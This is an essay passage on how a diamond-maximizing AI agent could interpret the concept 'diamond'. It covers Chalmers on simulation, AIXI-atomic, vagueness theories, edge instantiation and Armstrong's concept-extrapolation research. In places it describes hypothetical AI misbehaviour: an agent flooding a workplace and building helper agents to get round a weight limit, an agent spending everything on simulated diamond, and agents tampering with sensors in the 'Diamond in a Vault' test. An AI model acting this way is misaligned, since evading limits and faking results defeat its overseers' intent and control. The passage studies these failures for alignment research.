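Some things remain what they are when simulated on a computer. Grabarczyk observes that a virtual calculator seems to be a calculator, whereas a virtual Hitler is not Hitler.

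Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, separates the two groups using a thought experiment of Hilary Putnam's. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its lakes has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Its inhabitants call the liquid "water", but their word refers to XYZ while ours refers to H₂O. What the word means therefore depends partly on the speakers' surroundings. Chalmers thinks "hair", "electron" and the names of places work like this too.

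He argues that the meanings of "friend", "philosopher", "action" and "computer" don't depend on surroundings in this way, and calls such words semantically neutral. Someone who had spent their whole life connected to a simulation could truthfully say "I have friends", in our sense of the word, if the other people in it had minds. They could also truthfully say "I have hair", but their word "hair" would refer to virtual hair.

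By this test, "diamond" is the same kind of term as "water". If jewellers on Twin Earth had always sold some other hard, clear crystal under the name "diamond", their word would refer to that crystal.

In the counting rule, the word "four" is neutral, and "bound to" arguably is too, if it means only that one thing holds another in place, but "carbon" is not. If the builders dropped "carbon" and asked for things bound to four similar things, simulated diamond would fully qualify. That is the same loose description that also covered the silicon in a computer chip.

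The existing concept therefore seems to exclude simulated diamond for people outside the simulation. The causal theory of reference supports this, since the samples that gave "diamond" its meaning were stones, and a data structure doesn't share their inner constitution. The doubts about carbon-14 have little force here, because nobody ever used "diamond" for a pattern that could be implemented with beer cans.

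### If our universe is a computation

If our universe is running on a computer in some larger world, and simulated diamond isn't diamond, it may seem to follow that nobody has ever owned a diamond.

Chalmers rejects this conclusion. Physicists have already discovered that a chair's fundamental nature is quantum-mechanical, and they didn't infer that there are no chairs. If they found bits beneath quarks and electrons, they should conclude that chairs ultimately consist of bits. Likewise, a jeweller's diamond would still consist of carbon atoms, and carbon-14 would still have two more neutrons than carbon-12. People would have learned something new about what atoms are.

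The main objection is that simulated physical processes are not physical processes, so a computed universe contains only simulated carbon. Chalmers replies with two principles, rather than claiming that simulation and reality are always the same. First, any computation detailed enough to simulate the physical world, with an element for every particle, could turn out to underlie that world. Second, if a computation could do this, it doesn't matter what kind of machine runs it or why someone built the machine, even if they meant to make only a simulation.

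The second principle is easier to doubt. Someone who thinks matter needs a particular inner nature, beyond its pattern of cause and effect, will deny that just any machine could underlie it. Chalmers's best support is that people don't treat the existence of chairs as depending on what lies beneath quantum physics. Most of us would probably still call our stones diamonds whatever physicists found there.

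Space is a special difficulty for simulated diamond, because diamond's structure is a spatial arrangement of atoms, but the memory cells that hold the coordinates of an atom's neighbours could be anywhere in the machine. Chalmers replies that spatial words are like "water" and refer to whatever relations cause our experiences of space. He cites a thought experiment by his student Brad Thompson about a Doubled Earth, where "one metre" refers to what we would call two metres. He adds that physicists already take seriously the idea that space arises from something non-spatial, and that confirming it would not lead them to deny that space exists. If he is right, the tetrahedra in our diamonds are real even if we live in a simulation.

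One can accept all this and still exclude simulated diamond. Chalmers says that real hands consist of bits if we are in a simulation, but that virtual hands aren't hands if we are not. "Diamond" refers to the stones at the speaker's own level. A physicist's simulated crystal is one level down, so it isn't diamond whether or not we are in a simulation.

If our universe were itself computed, however, the grounds for excluding simulated diamond would change. In an ordinary universe, simulated diamond lacks carbon. In a computed universe, our diamonds would also consist of bits, and a physicist with an enormous computer might run the same laws. Under Chalmers's second principle, the difference in machinery would not matter. The two would still differ in their connection to us, because Chalmers says that a simulation is "simply a simulation" if nobody's experiences are linked to it in the right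 way. The distinction would then depend on a crystal's relation to the people speaking, much as ISO's definition depends on a stone's origin.

A robot that learned the concept "diamond" entirely inside a simulator might still use it to refer to simulated data after moving to a real workshop. Chalmers considers a person who enters a simulation for the first time and seems to see Las Vegas. Their word "Las Vegas" still refers to the city outside the simulation, because they have spent most of their life in the outside world. If machine concepts work the same way, the robot's builders would have to connect its concept to real diamond.

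### An agent that believes only in classical atoms

One of Arbital's examples shows what can happen when an agent excludes simulated diamond too rigidly. The agent is a modified AIXI, a theoretical agent with far more computing power than any real machine. AIXI treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about how its actions affect what it senses and the rewards it receives. It favours shorter programs, drops those that predict wrongly, and chooses the action with the greatest expected reward.

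Getting AIXI to pursue diamond is difficult because its representation of the world is unknown, and no general rule will extract the number of diamonds from an arbitrary program. The article therefore restricts the hypotheses to descriptions, in one known format, of universes made of classical atoms, which have no parts and obey the physics of about 1900. It calls the resulting agent AIXI-atomic.

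The counting rule now applies directly to every universe the agent can imagine. For each action a, the agent calculates

D(a) = Σ P(h) N(h, a)

where P(h) is the probability of atomic universe h and N(h, a) is the number of carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours that would exist there after the action. It chooses the action with the highest total over some finite period. The builders also supply a fixed rule for translating the simulated light that strikes its webcam into camera data.

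Then the agent sees the results of quantum experiments. No ordinary arrangement of classical atoms explains them, and the agent cannot consider a universe made of anything else. But classical atoms can form a computer that simulates quantum physics. The simplest hypothesis left is that the universe contains an enormous computer made of atoms, which simulates nuclear and quantum physics and controls what the webcam shows.

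The agent's evidence now leads it to treat our world as the contents of that computer's memory. If it pressed a button that made a tonne of diamond in our world, it would expect the numbers in the giant computer to change, but it would not expect any more carbon atoms to form four bonds outside. Pressing the button would therefore score no better than doing nothing, and the agent would prefer any action with even a tiny chance of increasing the diamond in the supposed outer universe. Arbital says it isn't obvious what the agent would do, but it would have no reason to make our kind of diamond or to preserve what already exists.

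AIXI-atomic never counts a simulated diamond, which is consistent with Searle's view of simulation. However, its goal applies only to carbon atoms that are basic constituents of the world. The carbon atoms in our diamonds have parts, so AIXI-atomic doesn't count them and has concluded that all the diamond people have ever handled is simulated.

Arbital points out that giving quark universes zero probability has the same effect on behaviour as allowing them but giving them all the same score. Suppose an agent does allow them, with total probability q, and scores each one c. Its expected score for an action is then

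qc + Σ P(h) N(h, a)

with the sum taken over the atomic universes alone. The term qc is the same whatever the agent does, so it can't affect which action comes out best. Even if q is 99.9999%, the remaining sliver of probability determines every choice, as it did for the system in Soares's example. Teaching the agent that quarks exist would therefore not repair it unless the builders also changed what it counts.

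Builders today know about quantum mechanics, so they wouldn't make this exact mistake, but they could make the same kind with quantum fields, which may consist of something more basic. The table compares AIXI-atomic's definition of carbon with two alternatives.

| What counts as carbon | Our diamonds | Diamond simulated on our computers | Our diamonds, if the universe is a computation |
|---|---|---|---|
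| Atoms with no parts | No | No | No |
| The kind of atom found in our surroundings | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anything that plays carbon's role | Yes | Yes, if detailed enough | Yes |

The middle row is consistent with Chalmers's view and is probably what the builders want, but the agent has to identify "our surroundings" correctly. Arbital suggests pointing to diamonds as the causes of labelled pictures, but describes a way this could fail, which it credits to Paul Christiano. Superintelligent agents elsewhere could predictably run many simulated copies of the maximizer, each with the same evidence as the original. If the maximizer knew this, it might conclude that it was probably one of the copies. The most likely cause of its pictures would then be whatever the simulators had chosen, which might not resemble diamond.

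## What the four cases share and where they differ

Until the 1950s, every diamond anyone had handled came from nature, consisted of carbon with stable nuclei and was a solid object. As far as anyone knew, they all had the same cubic lattice too. Because these features always occurred together, people never had to say which ones made a stone a diamond.

Each of the four cases differs from ordinary diamond in a different feature. A laboratory-grown stone differs in origin, a carbon-14 crystal in constituents, and hexagonal diamond in structure. Simulated diamond differs in substrate, meaning whatever carries the pattern, and this is a much larger change because it also removes the carbon.

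Shapiro and Roberts (2019) discuss a similar change to the word "mother" in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, using an example from the philosopher Simon Blackburn. Speakers could once assume that the woman who produced the egg also carried the child. Medicine has since made it possible for these to be two women, and the older use of the word doesn't determine which is the "real" mother.

### Who has decided, and what is left to find out

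| Case | What varies | Would more facts settle it? | Who has settled it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory-grown | Origin | No, speakers must say which sense they mean | Regulators and standards bodies, in opposite ways |
| Other isotopes | Constituents | Not now, though philosophers dispute whether it was once a matter of discovery | Chemists, in the 1920s |
| Hexagonal | Structure | Not since 2026 | Nobody, for the ordinary word |
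| Simulated | Substrate | Only if we may be in a simulation ourselves | No official body, but ordinary usage excludes it |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes borderline cases that further inquiry would settle from those that no inquiry could. For example, a boy may look borderline obese until someone weighs and measures him. Similar inquiry settled whether hexagonal diamond exists, but it did not settle whether the material should be called diamond.

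An agent that declares a case unsettled without checking could also miss an existing answer. For example, a snake's tail begins where the ribs end, although people ask where it begins as though the question had no answer.

Shapiro and Roberts list three ways in which speakers deal with a case that their language leaves open, and carbon provides an example of each. Chemists decided that isotopes were forms of one element. The jewellery trade came to use "diamond" in two senses. Mineralogists coined the name "lonsdaleite" for what they took to be hexagonal diamond, and IUPAC describes its structure only as "diamond-like".

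*Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (Fine, 1975) illustrates the difference between a word with two senses and a word with an incomplete sense. Suppose a number is "nice" if it is above 15 and not nice if it is below 13. This definition is incomplete because it doesn't settle whether 14 is nice. Now suppose instead that "nice" has two complete definitions, "above 15" and "above 14". The number 15 is nice only on the second definition, and a speaker can clear up the matter by saying which they meant. Laboratory-grown diamond is like 15 under the two complete definitions, whereas hexagonal diamond is like 14 under the incomplete one.

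### Refinements

A refinement of a concept is a more exact version that agrees with all of its clear cases. If the maximizer's builders have chosen the material sense of "diamond", in which a stone's origin doesn't matter, one refinement is "carbon in diamond's own cubic lattice" and another is "carbon in any regular lattice where each atom has four carbon neighbours". The counting rule alone is not strictly a refinement, because it classifies some of the carbon in neopentane gas as diamond.

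A thing is clearly diamond if every acceptable refinement includes it, clearly not diamond if none does, and unsettled otherwise. Both refinements include ordinary cubic carbon crystals, and neither includes cubic zirconia. Only the broader one includes hexagonal diamond and BC8, so their status is unsettled.

Philosophers call this approach supervaluationism. Fine made the classic case for it, though he later became dissatisfied with it. On this account, a sentence is true if it is true under every acceptable way of making the language completely precise, false if it is false under all of them, and otherwise neither. Fine uses "vagueness" for any deficiency of meaning, so the method covers open texture as well as blurred boundaries along a scale.

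His main argument concerns logical connections between doubtful sentences. If a blob's colour is on the border between pink and red, "it is pink" and "it is red" are both doubtful, but "it is pink and red" is plainly false, because no way of making the two words precise makes both apply. If the blob is also borderline small, "it is pink and small" remains doubtful. If we label each doubtful sentence "indefinite" and work out combinations from the labels alone, we cannot distinguish these two combinations.

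An agent can use these connections to draw conclusions about diamond even where the concept is unsettled. If two hexagonal crystals are identical, either both are diamond or neither is. A vault with 100 tonnes of cubic diamond and 300 tonnes of hexagonal diamond contains 100 tonnes of diamond on the narrow refinement and 400 on the broad one. So it is true that the vault contains at least 100 tonnes of diamond, and neither true nor false that it contains at least 200.

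People sometimes have good reasons to refine the same concept in different ways. Shapiro (2025), in *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories*, illustrates this with the history of the word "polyhedron", a solid with flat faces. In cubes and pyramids, the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 2. The formula fails for a solid shaped like a picture frame. Some mathematicians denied that the frame was a proper polyhedron, while others accepted it and looked for a more general formula. Shapiro argues that earlier usage had not settled whether the frame was a polyhedron, and that both approaches proved fruitful.

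It is debatable whether people who refine a concept are still using the old one. Fine holds that a decision can close a gap by extending a word's meaning without changing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes a stricter view, on which a speaker can't make "child" literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it. If Fine is right, an agent that adopts a refinement of "diamond" is still pursuing its original goal. On the stricter view, it has switched to a close substitute. The builders may not mind if the substitute gives the same answer in every clear case, but they should know the agent has made a choice.

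Supervaluationism has its own difficulties. "Acceptable" is itself vague, so the unsettled region has blurred edges too. For crystals that mix cubic and hexagonal layers, every complete refinement of "cubic diamond" has a cutoff at some exact percentage of hexagonal layers. Supervaluationists must therefore accept that there is an exact percentage at which cubic diamond stops, even though it is not true of any particular percentage that it is the cutoff.

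### A boundary nobody can find

Timothy Williamson argued in 1994 that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can discover, a view called epistemicism. This view implies that a crystal stops being cubic diamond at one particular percentage of hexagonal layers.

Williamson's explanation is that a boundary depends on the way many people use a word, and that this dependence is too complicated for anyone to trace. If they had used the word slightly differently, the boundary would have been elsewhere. Anyone who named the correct percentage would be right only by luck, so they wouldn't know it.

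On this view, pure hexagonal diamond also either already is diamond or isn't. Williamson has suggested that a statement is false if nothing makes it true. So if nothing in past usage makes the concept of diamond apply to hexagonal diamond, it would seem to fall outside the concept by default.

Many philosophers find hidden boundaries unbelievable, but MacFarlane (2019) points out in *How to Resist Epistemicism* that rival theories have them too. Even if "this man is tall" can be neither true nor false, there is still an unknowable boundary between the shortest man it is true of and the tallest man it isn't true of.

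MacFarlane's own argument against hidden boundaries starts from the fact that speakers intend their hearers to recognise what they mean. Someone who asks for a few of the large apples on a table has rarely settled on a minimum diameter, so the hearer has no exact figure to recognise. Speaker and hearer rely only on rough limits that both know, and an exact boundary that neither knows would add nothing to the conversation. This is persuasive for "large", because speakers adjust its standard to suit their purposes, but less so for "diamond", because people regularly use names for materials while leaving the exact limits to experts.

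### What each view means for an agent

If the concept of diamond has a hidden boundary, an agent that doubts whether hexagonal diamond counts is ignorant in the ordinary way. The agent can assign a probability to each answer and weigh the outcomes accordingly, as it would for a coin toss. How people use the word is evidence of where the boundary lies, but people can't tell the agent exactly where it is.

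If several refinements are equally acceptable, the agent is not ignorant of anything, and it is less obvious how it should choose. *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (Williams 2014) examines this problem with a story about Alpha, who cares only about himself. He is about to enter a machine that changes people so much that it will be indeterminate whether the person who comes out, Omega, is still Alpha. He can invest money now so that Omega will be rich, or spend it on a party.

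| Alpha's choice | Value if Alpha is Omega | Value if he isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 100 | −100 |
| Party | 10 | −90 |

If the chance of survival were even, investing would be worth 0 on average and the party −40, so Alpha should invest. But here it is indeterminate which column applies. Investing is better on one refinement and the party on the other, and Alpha has no odds for averaging them.

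Williams considers a rule called Caprice, which permits any act that is best on at least one refinement. Williams also proposes a stricter rule, Randomize, which has the agent choose each act with a probability equal to the share of refinements that favour it. A diamond maximizer following Caprice could count hexagonal diamond or exclude it without making a mistake.

An agent that chose afresh each morning might make hexagonal diamond one day and break it up for its carbon the next. Williams discusses two remedies. The agent could keep track of its past choices and avoid conflicting with them, or it could make an arbitrary judgement when forced to act. *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy* objects to Williams's theory and argues that no rule of rationality essentially links one time to another. Even if that is right, builders who wanted diamond would have a practical reason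 to prefer an agent that didn't undo its own work.

### Why rare cases matter to a maximizer

Hexagonal diamond exists only as tiny laboratory specimens, so someone shopping for a ring can ignore it. But it matters to a maximizer, which searches for whatever satisfies its goal with the fewest resources, however rare that is today.

Yudkowsky calls the general problem edge instantiation. The Alignment Forum's *Edge instantiation* presents the hypothesis that for most goals people might write down or teach, the highest-scoring outcome lies at an extreme that looks strange to them. Loose wording only partly explains this. An agent that picked at random from everything its goal covered might well pick something normal, but one that searches for the highest score systematically tends toward extremes.

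The computer scientist Stuart Russell has observed that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push unconstrained features to extreme values. For instance, an agent that maximizes the number of smiling faces might make each one the size of a molecule.

For simulated diamond, the definition could leave the level of detail unconstrained. If the score depended only on the number of simulated atoms, the agent would save memory by leaving out the electrons, then the velocities, and then anything else the definition didn't require. Since a perfect crystal repeats, a program could store one cube of eight atoms and the number of copies. Increasing that number would take almost no extra memory.

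Patching a goal often leads to another extreme. In one Alignment Forum example, builders ask an agent to fill a cauldron, and it floods the workplace. When they forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, it builds other agents to move the water. Replacing "as much as possible" with a quota doesn't fully solve the problem either. An agent that needs only four buckets in the cauldron might keep refilling it to raise the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99%.

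Yudkowsky notes that an exact definition should in theory avoid edge instantiation. But exactness doesn't help if the definition includes something that is easy to make and that nobody wanted. A doubtful case has little effect if it is as hard to make as BC8.

### One budget, three products

Suppose a maximizer must use a fixed stock of resources to make either 100 units of ordinary cubic diamond, 300 units of hexagonal diamond or 1,000,000 units of simulated diamond. A unit is a fixed number of atoms, real or simulated. These figures are invented, and hexagonal diamond is actually harder to make than cubic diamond at present.

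The agent is certain that ordinary diamond counts towards its goal. It assigns a probability of 0.5 to hexagonal diamond counting and 0.01 to simulated diamond counting. The case against simulated diamond is strong, but the agent's probability is not zero because it may have misunderstood what its builders meant.

On the hidden-boundary view, these probabilities are degrees of belief about a fact. A supervaluationist could treat the 0.5 as the share of acceptable ways of making "diamond" precise that include hexagonal diamond. Williams uses this share as a measure of degree of truth.

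The two doubts are independent, so learning that hexagonal diamond counts would not change the probability that simulated diamond does. There are four possibilities, and the last three columns of the table show how many units would count in each.

| What counts besides cubic diamond | Probability | Make cubic | Make hexagonal | Make simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.495 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
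| Hexagonal only | 0.495 | 100 | 300 | 0 |
| Simulated only | 0.005 | 100 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Both | 0.005 | 100 | 300 | 1,000,000 |

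## Extrapolating the concept

The agent can choose among these products by working out for itself how the concept of diamond extends to new materials. Alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong calls this concept extrapolation. In its simplest form, the agent treats each possible extension as a hypothesis about its goal and weighs it by its probability.

### The expected-value answer

For each product, the agent multiplies the units that would count in each row of the table by the probability of that row, then adds up the column:

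- Cubic diamond: 1 × 100 = 100
- Hexagonal diamond: 0.5 × 300 = 150
- Simulated diamond: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000

The agent therefore spends everything on simulated diamond, although it is 99% sure that the result will contain no diamond at all.

Estimating the probabilities more carefully would hardly help, because the agent will prefer simulated diamond to ordinary diamond whenever it thinks there is more than a 1 in 10,000 chance that simulated diamond counts. That threshold falls as simulation takes fewer resources. If the program could represent more copies just by storing a larger number, a few extra digits would multiply the total a billionfold and lower the threshold to 1 in ten trillion. No sensible agent would be so sure that its builders meant to exclude simulated diamond.

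### Is the mistake to treat the concept as an uncertain fact?

For hexagonal diamond, it may be a mistake to treat the 0.5 as a probability. Unless "diamond" has a sharp boundary that we don't know, the 0.5 is only the share of acceptable ways of making the word precise that count hexagonal diamond as diamond, and the agent need not use that share as betting odds.

Simulated diamond is different, because the 0.01 is the chance that the agent has misunderstood its builders, and what they meant is largely a matter of fact. An agent that averaged over ordinary uncertainty but not over unsettled cases would still arrive at 10,000.

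Another weakness of the agent's calculation is that it treats a simulated unit under one hypothesis as worth exactly as much as a real unit under another. The hypotheses describe different goals, "make carbon crystals" and "make anything that plays the role of carbon crystals", and knowing the probability of each doesn't determine how much a unit under one is worth relative to a unit under the other. This problem wouldn't arise if the agent were only uncertain about how many stones a sealed crate contained, because a stone would be worth the same whatever the number.

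It could instead measure each result as a share of the best possible score under the same hypothesis. That score is 100 if only cubic diamond counts, 300 if hexagonal diamond counts too, and a million if simulated diamond counts.

| | Make cubic | Make hexagonal | Make simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected units | 100 | 150 | 10,000 |
| Expected share of the best score | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

On this scale the agent makes cubic diamond, and it would still do so if simulation took fewer resources, because no share can exceed 1. But the best score depends on what the agent can currently make, so a new product could change how the agent ranks the old ones, even if the agent never chooses the new one.

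Armstrong suggests a compromise in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview for a podcast about AI risk. The agent could add up the logarithms of its scores under each hypothesis. Every doubling of a score then adds the same amount, so the millionth unit of simulated diamond adds almost nothing. If the agent also weights each logarithm by the probability of its hypothesis, it does best by devoting about 74% of its resources to cubic diamond, 25% to hexagonal and 1% to simulated.

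That is a much more reasonable plan, but Armstrong calls such mixtures a placeholder, not a full method. He also defends them by pointing out that people get diminishing returns from most things they value. But for a diamond maximizer, by definition, twice as much diamond is twice as good. Builders who gave it a logarithmic utility function would be changing its goal, though probably to one they would prefer.

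### Model splintering

So far the agent has received its hypotheses ready-made. Most of Armstrong's programme concerns how a system could come up with them.

*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, describes most human concepts as standing for collections of features that usually go together. Before the twentieth century, for example, people could define death as a stopped heart because it reliably went with permanent unresponsiveness and decay. A police robot with that definition would now arrest heart-transplant surgeons. Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for this kind of breakdown, in which the world, or someone's model of it, changes until the old concepts no longer apply cleanly.

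Franklin and colleagues exempt only concepts that mathematics can fully express, which would include the "four" in the counting rule but not the "carbon".

Armstrong has also given a more formal account. Suppose an agent has a reward function R that applies to the features in its old model, and then adopts a model with more features. An extension of R is a reward function on the new features that agrees with R wherever the old model worked. The reward has splintered if it has several simple extensions that disagree about things that might occur, or if it has none.

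Suppose an agent is rewarded for diamonds, and its old model records only whether a stone is hard, clear carbon. Its new model also records how the layers of atoms stack. The reward could be extended to cubic crystals only, or to any crystal with four bonds per atom. These two extensions give the same reward for every mined gem but different rewards for hexagonal diamond, so the reward has splintered. If hexagonal diamond were impossible to make, the agent could have learned about stacking without its reward splintering.

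Extensions must be *simple*. Otherwise every concept would splinter all the time, because one can always invent an extension that reverses tomorrow. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pressed Armstrong on this using the example of the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions that keeps growing. A person who has always wanted a large bank balance might, consistent with all the evidence so far, want a small one once the blockchain passes a certain length.

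Armstrong answered that such an extension is needlessly complicated, that nothing else in human values behaves this way, and that people would reject it if asked. He added that odd extensions tend to cancel out. Filan objected that if "I value this" and "I value the opposite" cancelled, the agent would value nothing. Armstrong replied that a value that suddenly doubles is as good a hypothesis as one that suddenly vanishes, so the two cancel and leave the original value in place. He conceded that this looks just like the problem of induction, the puzzle of why past regularities are evidence about the future. Scientists face that problem too, so it isn't a special defect of his approach, but it does mean that the agent needs some prior sense of which extensions are natural.

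### From a repainted car to a new physics

Armstrong places all such changes on one continuum, from repainting a car, which obviously leaves it a car, to changing the agent's basic picture of reality, after which it may be quite unclear how to carry on.

An old concept can have one successor, several or none. Armstrong thinks the concept of energy carried over fairly smoothly from Newton's physics to Einstein's. Temperature split into the physicist's quantity, which relates energy to entropy, and the sensation of feeling hot or cold, which now belongs to neuroscience. The ancient Greek elements of air and fire have no real successor in physics, although the prediction that a rock will sink in a pond has survived.

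Armstrong says that an extension is easiest to find, and most likely to be unique, when the old concept was a rough approximation of something in the deeper theory, because the deeper theory then already contains the answer. This has worked well in physics, though he allows that the history may look tidier than it was because people have forgotten the rival extensions they discarded. The history of isotopes supports this, since "carbon" now seems to have had one obvious successor, although chemists once had two ways of talking about it.

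Carbon-14 diamond is therefore near the easy end of Armstrong's range, at least for anyone who thinks in terms of chemical elements. Hexagonal diamond is more like temperature: there are two good candidates, and no deeper theory favors either, since crystallography describes both structures equally well.

In the interview, Armstrong says there are many ways to extend the concept of diamond, but that people's preferences were clear in the setting where they first collected diamonds, and nothing suggests that those preferences should suddenly reverse elsewhere. This constraint is sensible, and it rules out an agent that starts burning its diamonds when it reaches Mars. It doesn't help decide whether hexagonal diamond counts as diamond, because neither answer would reverse those preferences.

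### Lions, huskies and smiling faces

Aligned AI began with image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. *What is Aligned AI / Stuart Armstrong working on?* illustrates the basic problem with training pictures in which every lion is in a desert and every husky is in snow. A classifier that uses only the background can label all of these pictures correctly. The company planned to keep every extension of the categories that was consistent with the training data, then pick a safe one.

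Two methods tackle the same problem using extra unlabelled pictures in which the features don't always occur together. DivDis, from *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), trains several classifiers that must all fit the labelled pictures but give statistically independent answers on the unlabelled ones. A few extra labels then show which classifier to keep. D-BAT, from *Agree to Disagree* (2022), pushes the classifiers to disagree as much as possible. Its experiments also confirmed that ordinary training picks up only the simplest feature.

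Unlabelled images can show which features are useful to separate. Armstrong describes a task in which each labelled image shows either two zeros or two ones, one above the other. A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But a program could use any curve of either digit as a feature, and the labelled data gives it no reason to group these hundreds of features into two. Unlabelled images that pair a zero with a one show that the useful division is between the top digit and the bottom digit. Similarly, an agent that had seen only mined diamonds would have little reason to separate "cubic" from "four-bonded" until it encountered, or at least imagined, a crystal with one property and not the other.

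Aligned AI later published a test called HappyFaces. The training images show smiling faces with the word HAPPY written across them and unsmiling faces with the word SAD. A program must use these, along with unlabelled images in which some faces and words conflict, to produce one classifier for expressions and one for words. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* reports that the company's method averaged 92.5% when one unlabelled image in ten was mismatched. Mostly random behaviour can reach 75%, so the result is further from perfect than it sounds, but still far above chance.

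*Unraveling the key components of OOD generalization via diversification* found that diversification methods depend heavily on the underlying learning algorithm. Using the second-best algorithm lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, and generating more hypotheses did not solve the problem.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) moved from pictures to agents that play *CoinRun*, a simple platform game in which the agent must collect a coin while avoiding monsters and lava. In training, the coin was always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. The researchers then put the coin in random places and tested each agent on 50,000 levels.

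| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| Averages both hypotheses | 65.4% |
| Told which hypothesis is right | 71.7% |

The ordinary agent did barely better than one that just moved right, and it sometimes jumped endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. The Aligned AI agent explored 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward and formed two hypotheses that matched the two goals. One answer from a person was then enough to select the coin as the goal. Averaging the two goals, without any answer, achieved more than half of the improvement that selecting the coin did. Averaging works here because the goals rarely conflict: an agent can pick up the coin on its way to the right. A diamond maximizer with a fixed budget has to make trade-offs, since whatever it spends on one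 product it can't spend on another.

### The method since 2025

Aligned AI kept its algorithm, ACE, private for some years before Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) explained it in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. Two classifiers train on the same labelled data. The program then finds the unlabelled cases on which they are already most likely to disagree and trains them to disagree more confidently on those. It leaves the other cases alone, so the classifiers are not trained to disagree about an ordinary husky.

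The user has to set a minimum for how often the two concepts conflict in the new data. Daniels and colleagues tested minimums of 10% and 50% on six datasets of images and text. With a minimum of 10%, ACE did better than the older methods when the concepts conflicted in 10% of cases. With a minimum of 50%, ACE did best when they conflicted in at least half of cases, and did poorly when they conflicted in fewer. The team also proposes a way to estimate the right setting, but describes it as somewhat ad hoc.

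Another test used Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and water birds in which the background usually matches the bird. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Method | Type of bird | Background | Type of bird, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 |
| ACE, 50% setting | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 |

ACE's main advantage is in the middle column. It found the background as a separate concept although every label it had was about birds.

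In one of the team's later tests, "Diamond in a Vault", an agent's actions may leave a diamond safe or may only make the sensors report that it is. The program must tell the real successes from the faked ones. ACE came within one percentage point of the best existing method, without using any sensor readings from the cases where tampering was possible. This is useful for the old problem of the agent that feeds pictures to its own webcam. But the test concerns whether a diamond is present, with no disagreement about what counts as one.

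In the other benchmarks, too, the researchers know whether they meant lions or deserts, and the program has to include that answer among its hypotheses. Armstrong thinks this is most of the difficulty, and for lions he is probably right. With hexagonal diamond, an agent could generate both candidates perfectly and still find that nobody had meant either one. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge another limit, that classifiers can learn to disagree over features unrelated to the intended concept.

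Armstrong (2026), in *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, proposes a new research team to continue the work. The team would teach systems to notice when a situation is unfamiliar in a way that matters to people's values, work out which concepts apply, and extend them. This is still a plan, but noticing unfamiliar situations would be valuable even if the other two parts failed.

### Turner and Soares on unfamiliar cases

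Alex Turner's 2022 proposal does not use an explicit list of hypotheses. His robot would acquire a motive that responds to objects resembling the diamonds it encountered in training, and it would judge anything new by the motives it already had. Turner expects a capable agent to protect its attraction to diamonds, because losing that attraction would lead to fewer diamonds. Whether such an agent pursued hexagonal diamond would depend on which similarities its training had happened to teach it to value.

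Nate Soares replied in October 2022 that the training would also instil much else. The agent might come to value glitter, the shapes of cut stones, or being near diamonds instead of there being more of them. Soares also argued that a robot trained only around diamonds would never learn to think well, and that the harder tasks needed to make it intelligent would give it other motives with little connection to diamond. Once it could reflect on and reconcile its motives, small differences in how it did so could greatly change what it ended up pursuing.

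CoinRun is a small example in Soares's favour, because an ordinary agent learned to go right when its trainers wanted it to get coins. The penalties in Turner's training scheme partly address this problem by teaching the robot that glitter isn't enough, much as moving the coin during training would have taught the CoinRun agent that the right-hand wall wasn't the goal. But trainers can separate only the features they think of and can find examples of. Before 2025, for example, nobody could have shown a robot a sizeable piece of hexagonal diamond. Turner's optimism seems fair for ordinary stones, but Soares's argument is stronger for unfamiliar ones.

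### Do language models already know what "diamond" means?

A natural objection is that language models have made all this obsolete. They can explain the counting rule, the FTC's definition and the difference between cubic and hexagonal stacking, so perhaps a builder need only tell one to make diamond in the ordinary sense of the word.

In 2015 it was hard to see how a program could acquire the concept of diamond at all. That part of the problem now looks much easier, but it is less clear how well models match people's judgments at the edges of a concept.

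*From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compared more than 40 language models with classic psychological data, including people's ratings of 449 items in 18 categories. People had judged how typical each item was of its category and whether it belonged at all. For example, a dress is a more typical item of clothing than a sticking plaster, which may not count as clothing. The models sorted items into broadly the same categories as people did, but matched them less well on finer distinctions such as typicality.

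Other studies have had similar results. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found that LLaMA3-70B's internal representations tracked human categories well but diverged from human judgement on visual qualities. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) tested whether models could pick the more typical of two Italian examples of a category. The best model was almost 20% more accurate when people's own responses clearly separated the two examples than when they were close.

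Typicality differs from membership, since a penguin is an atypical bird but definitely a bird. But the psychologist James Hampton (2007) argues that typicality and vague membership both arise from the way people represent concepts, so a model that is unreliable on one is likely to be unreliable on the other. Newer models may well do better than the ones in these studies.

In a related test, *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) measured how one model, Claude Haiku, converted ten vague intensity words into numbers, and found that it compressed the differences between them. The same task has not yet been given to people, so the compression may reflect real ambiguity in English rather than a fault in the model.

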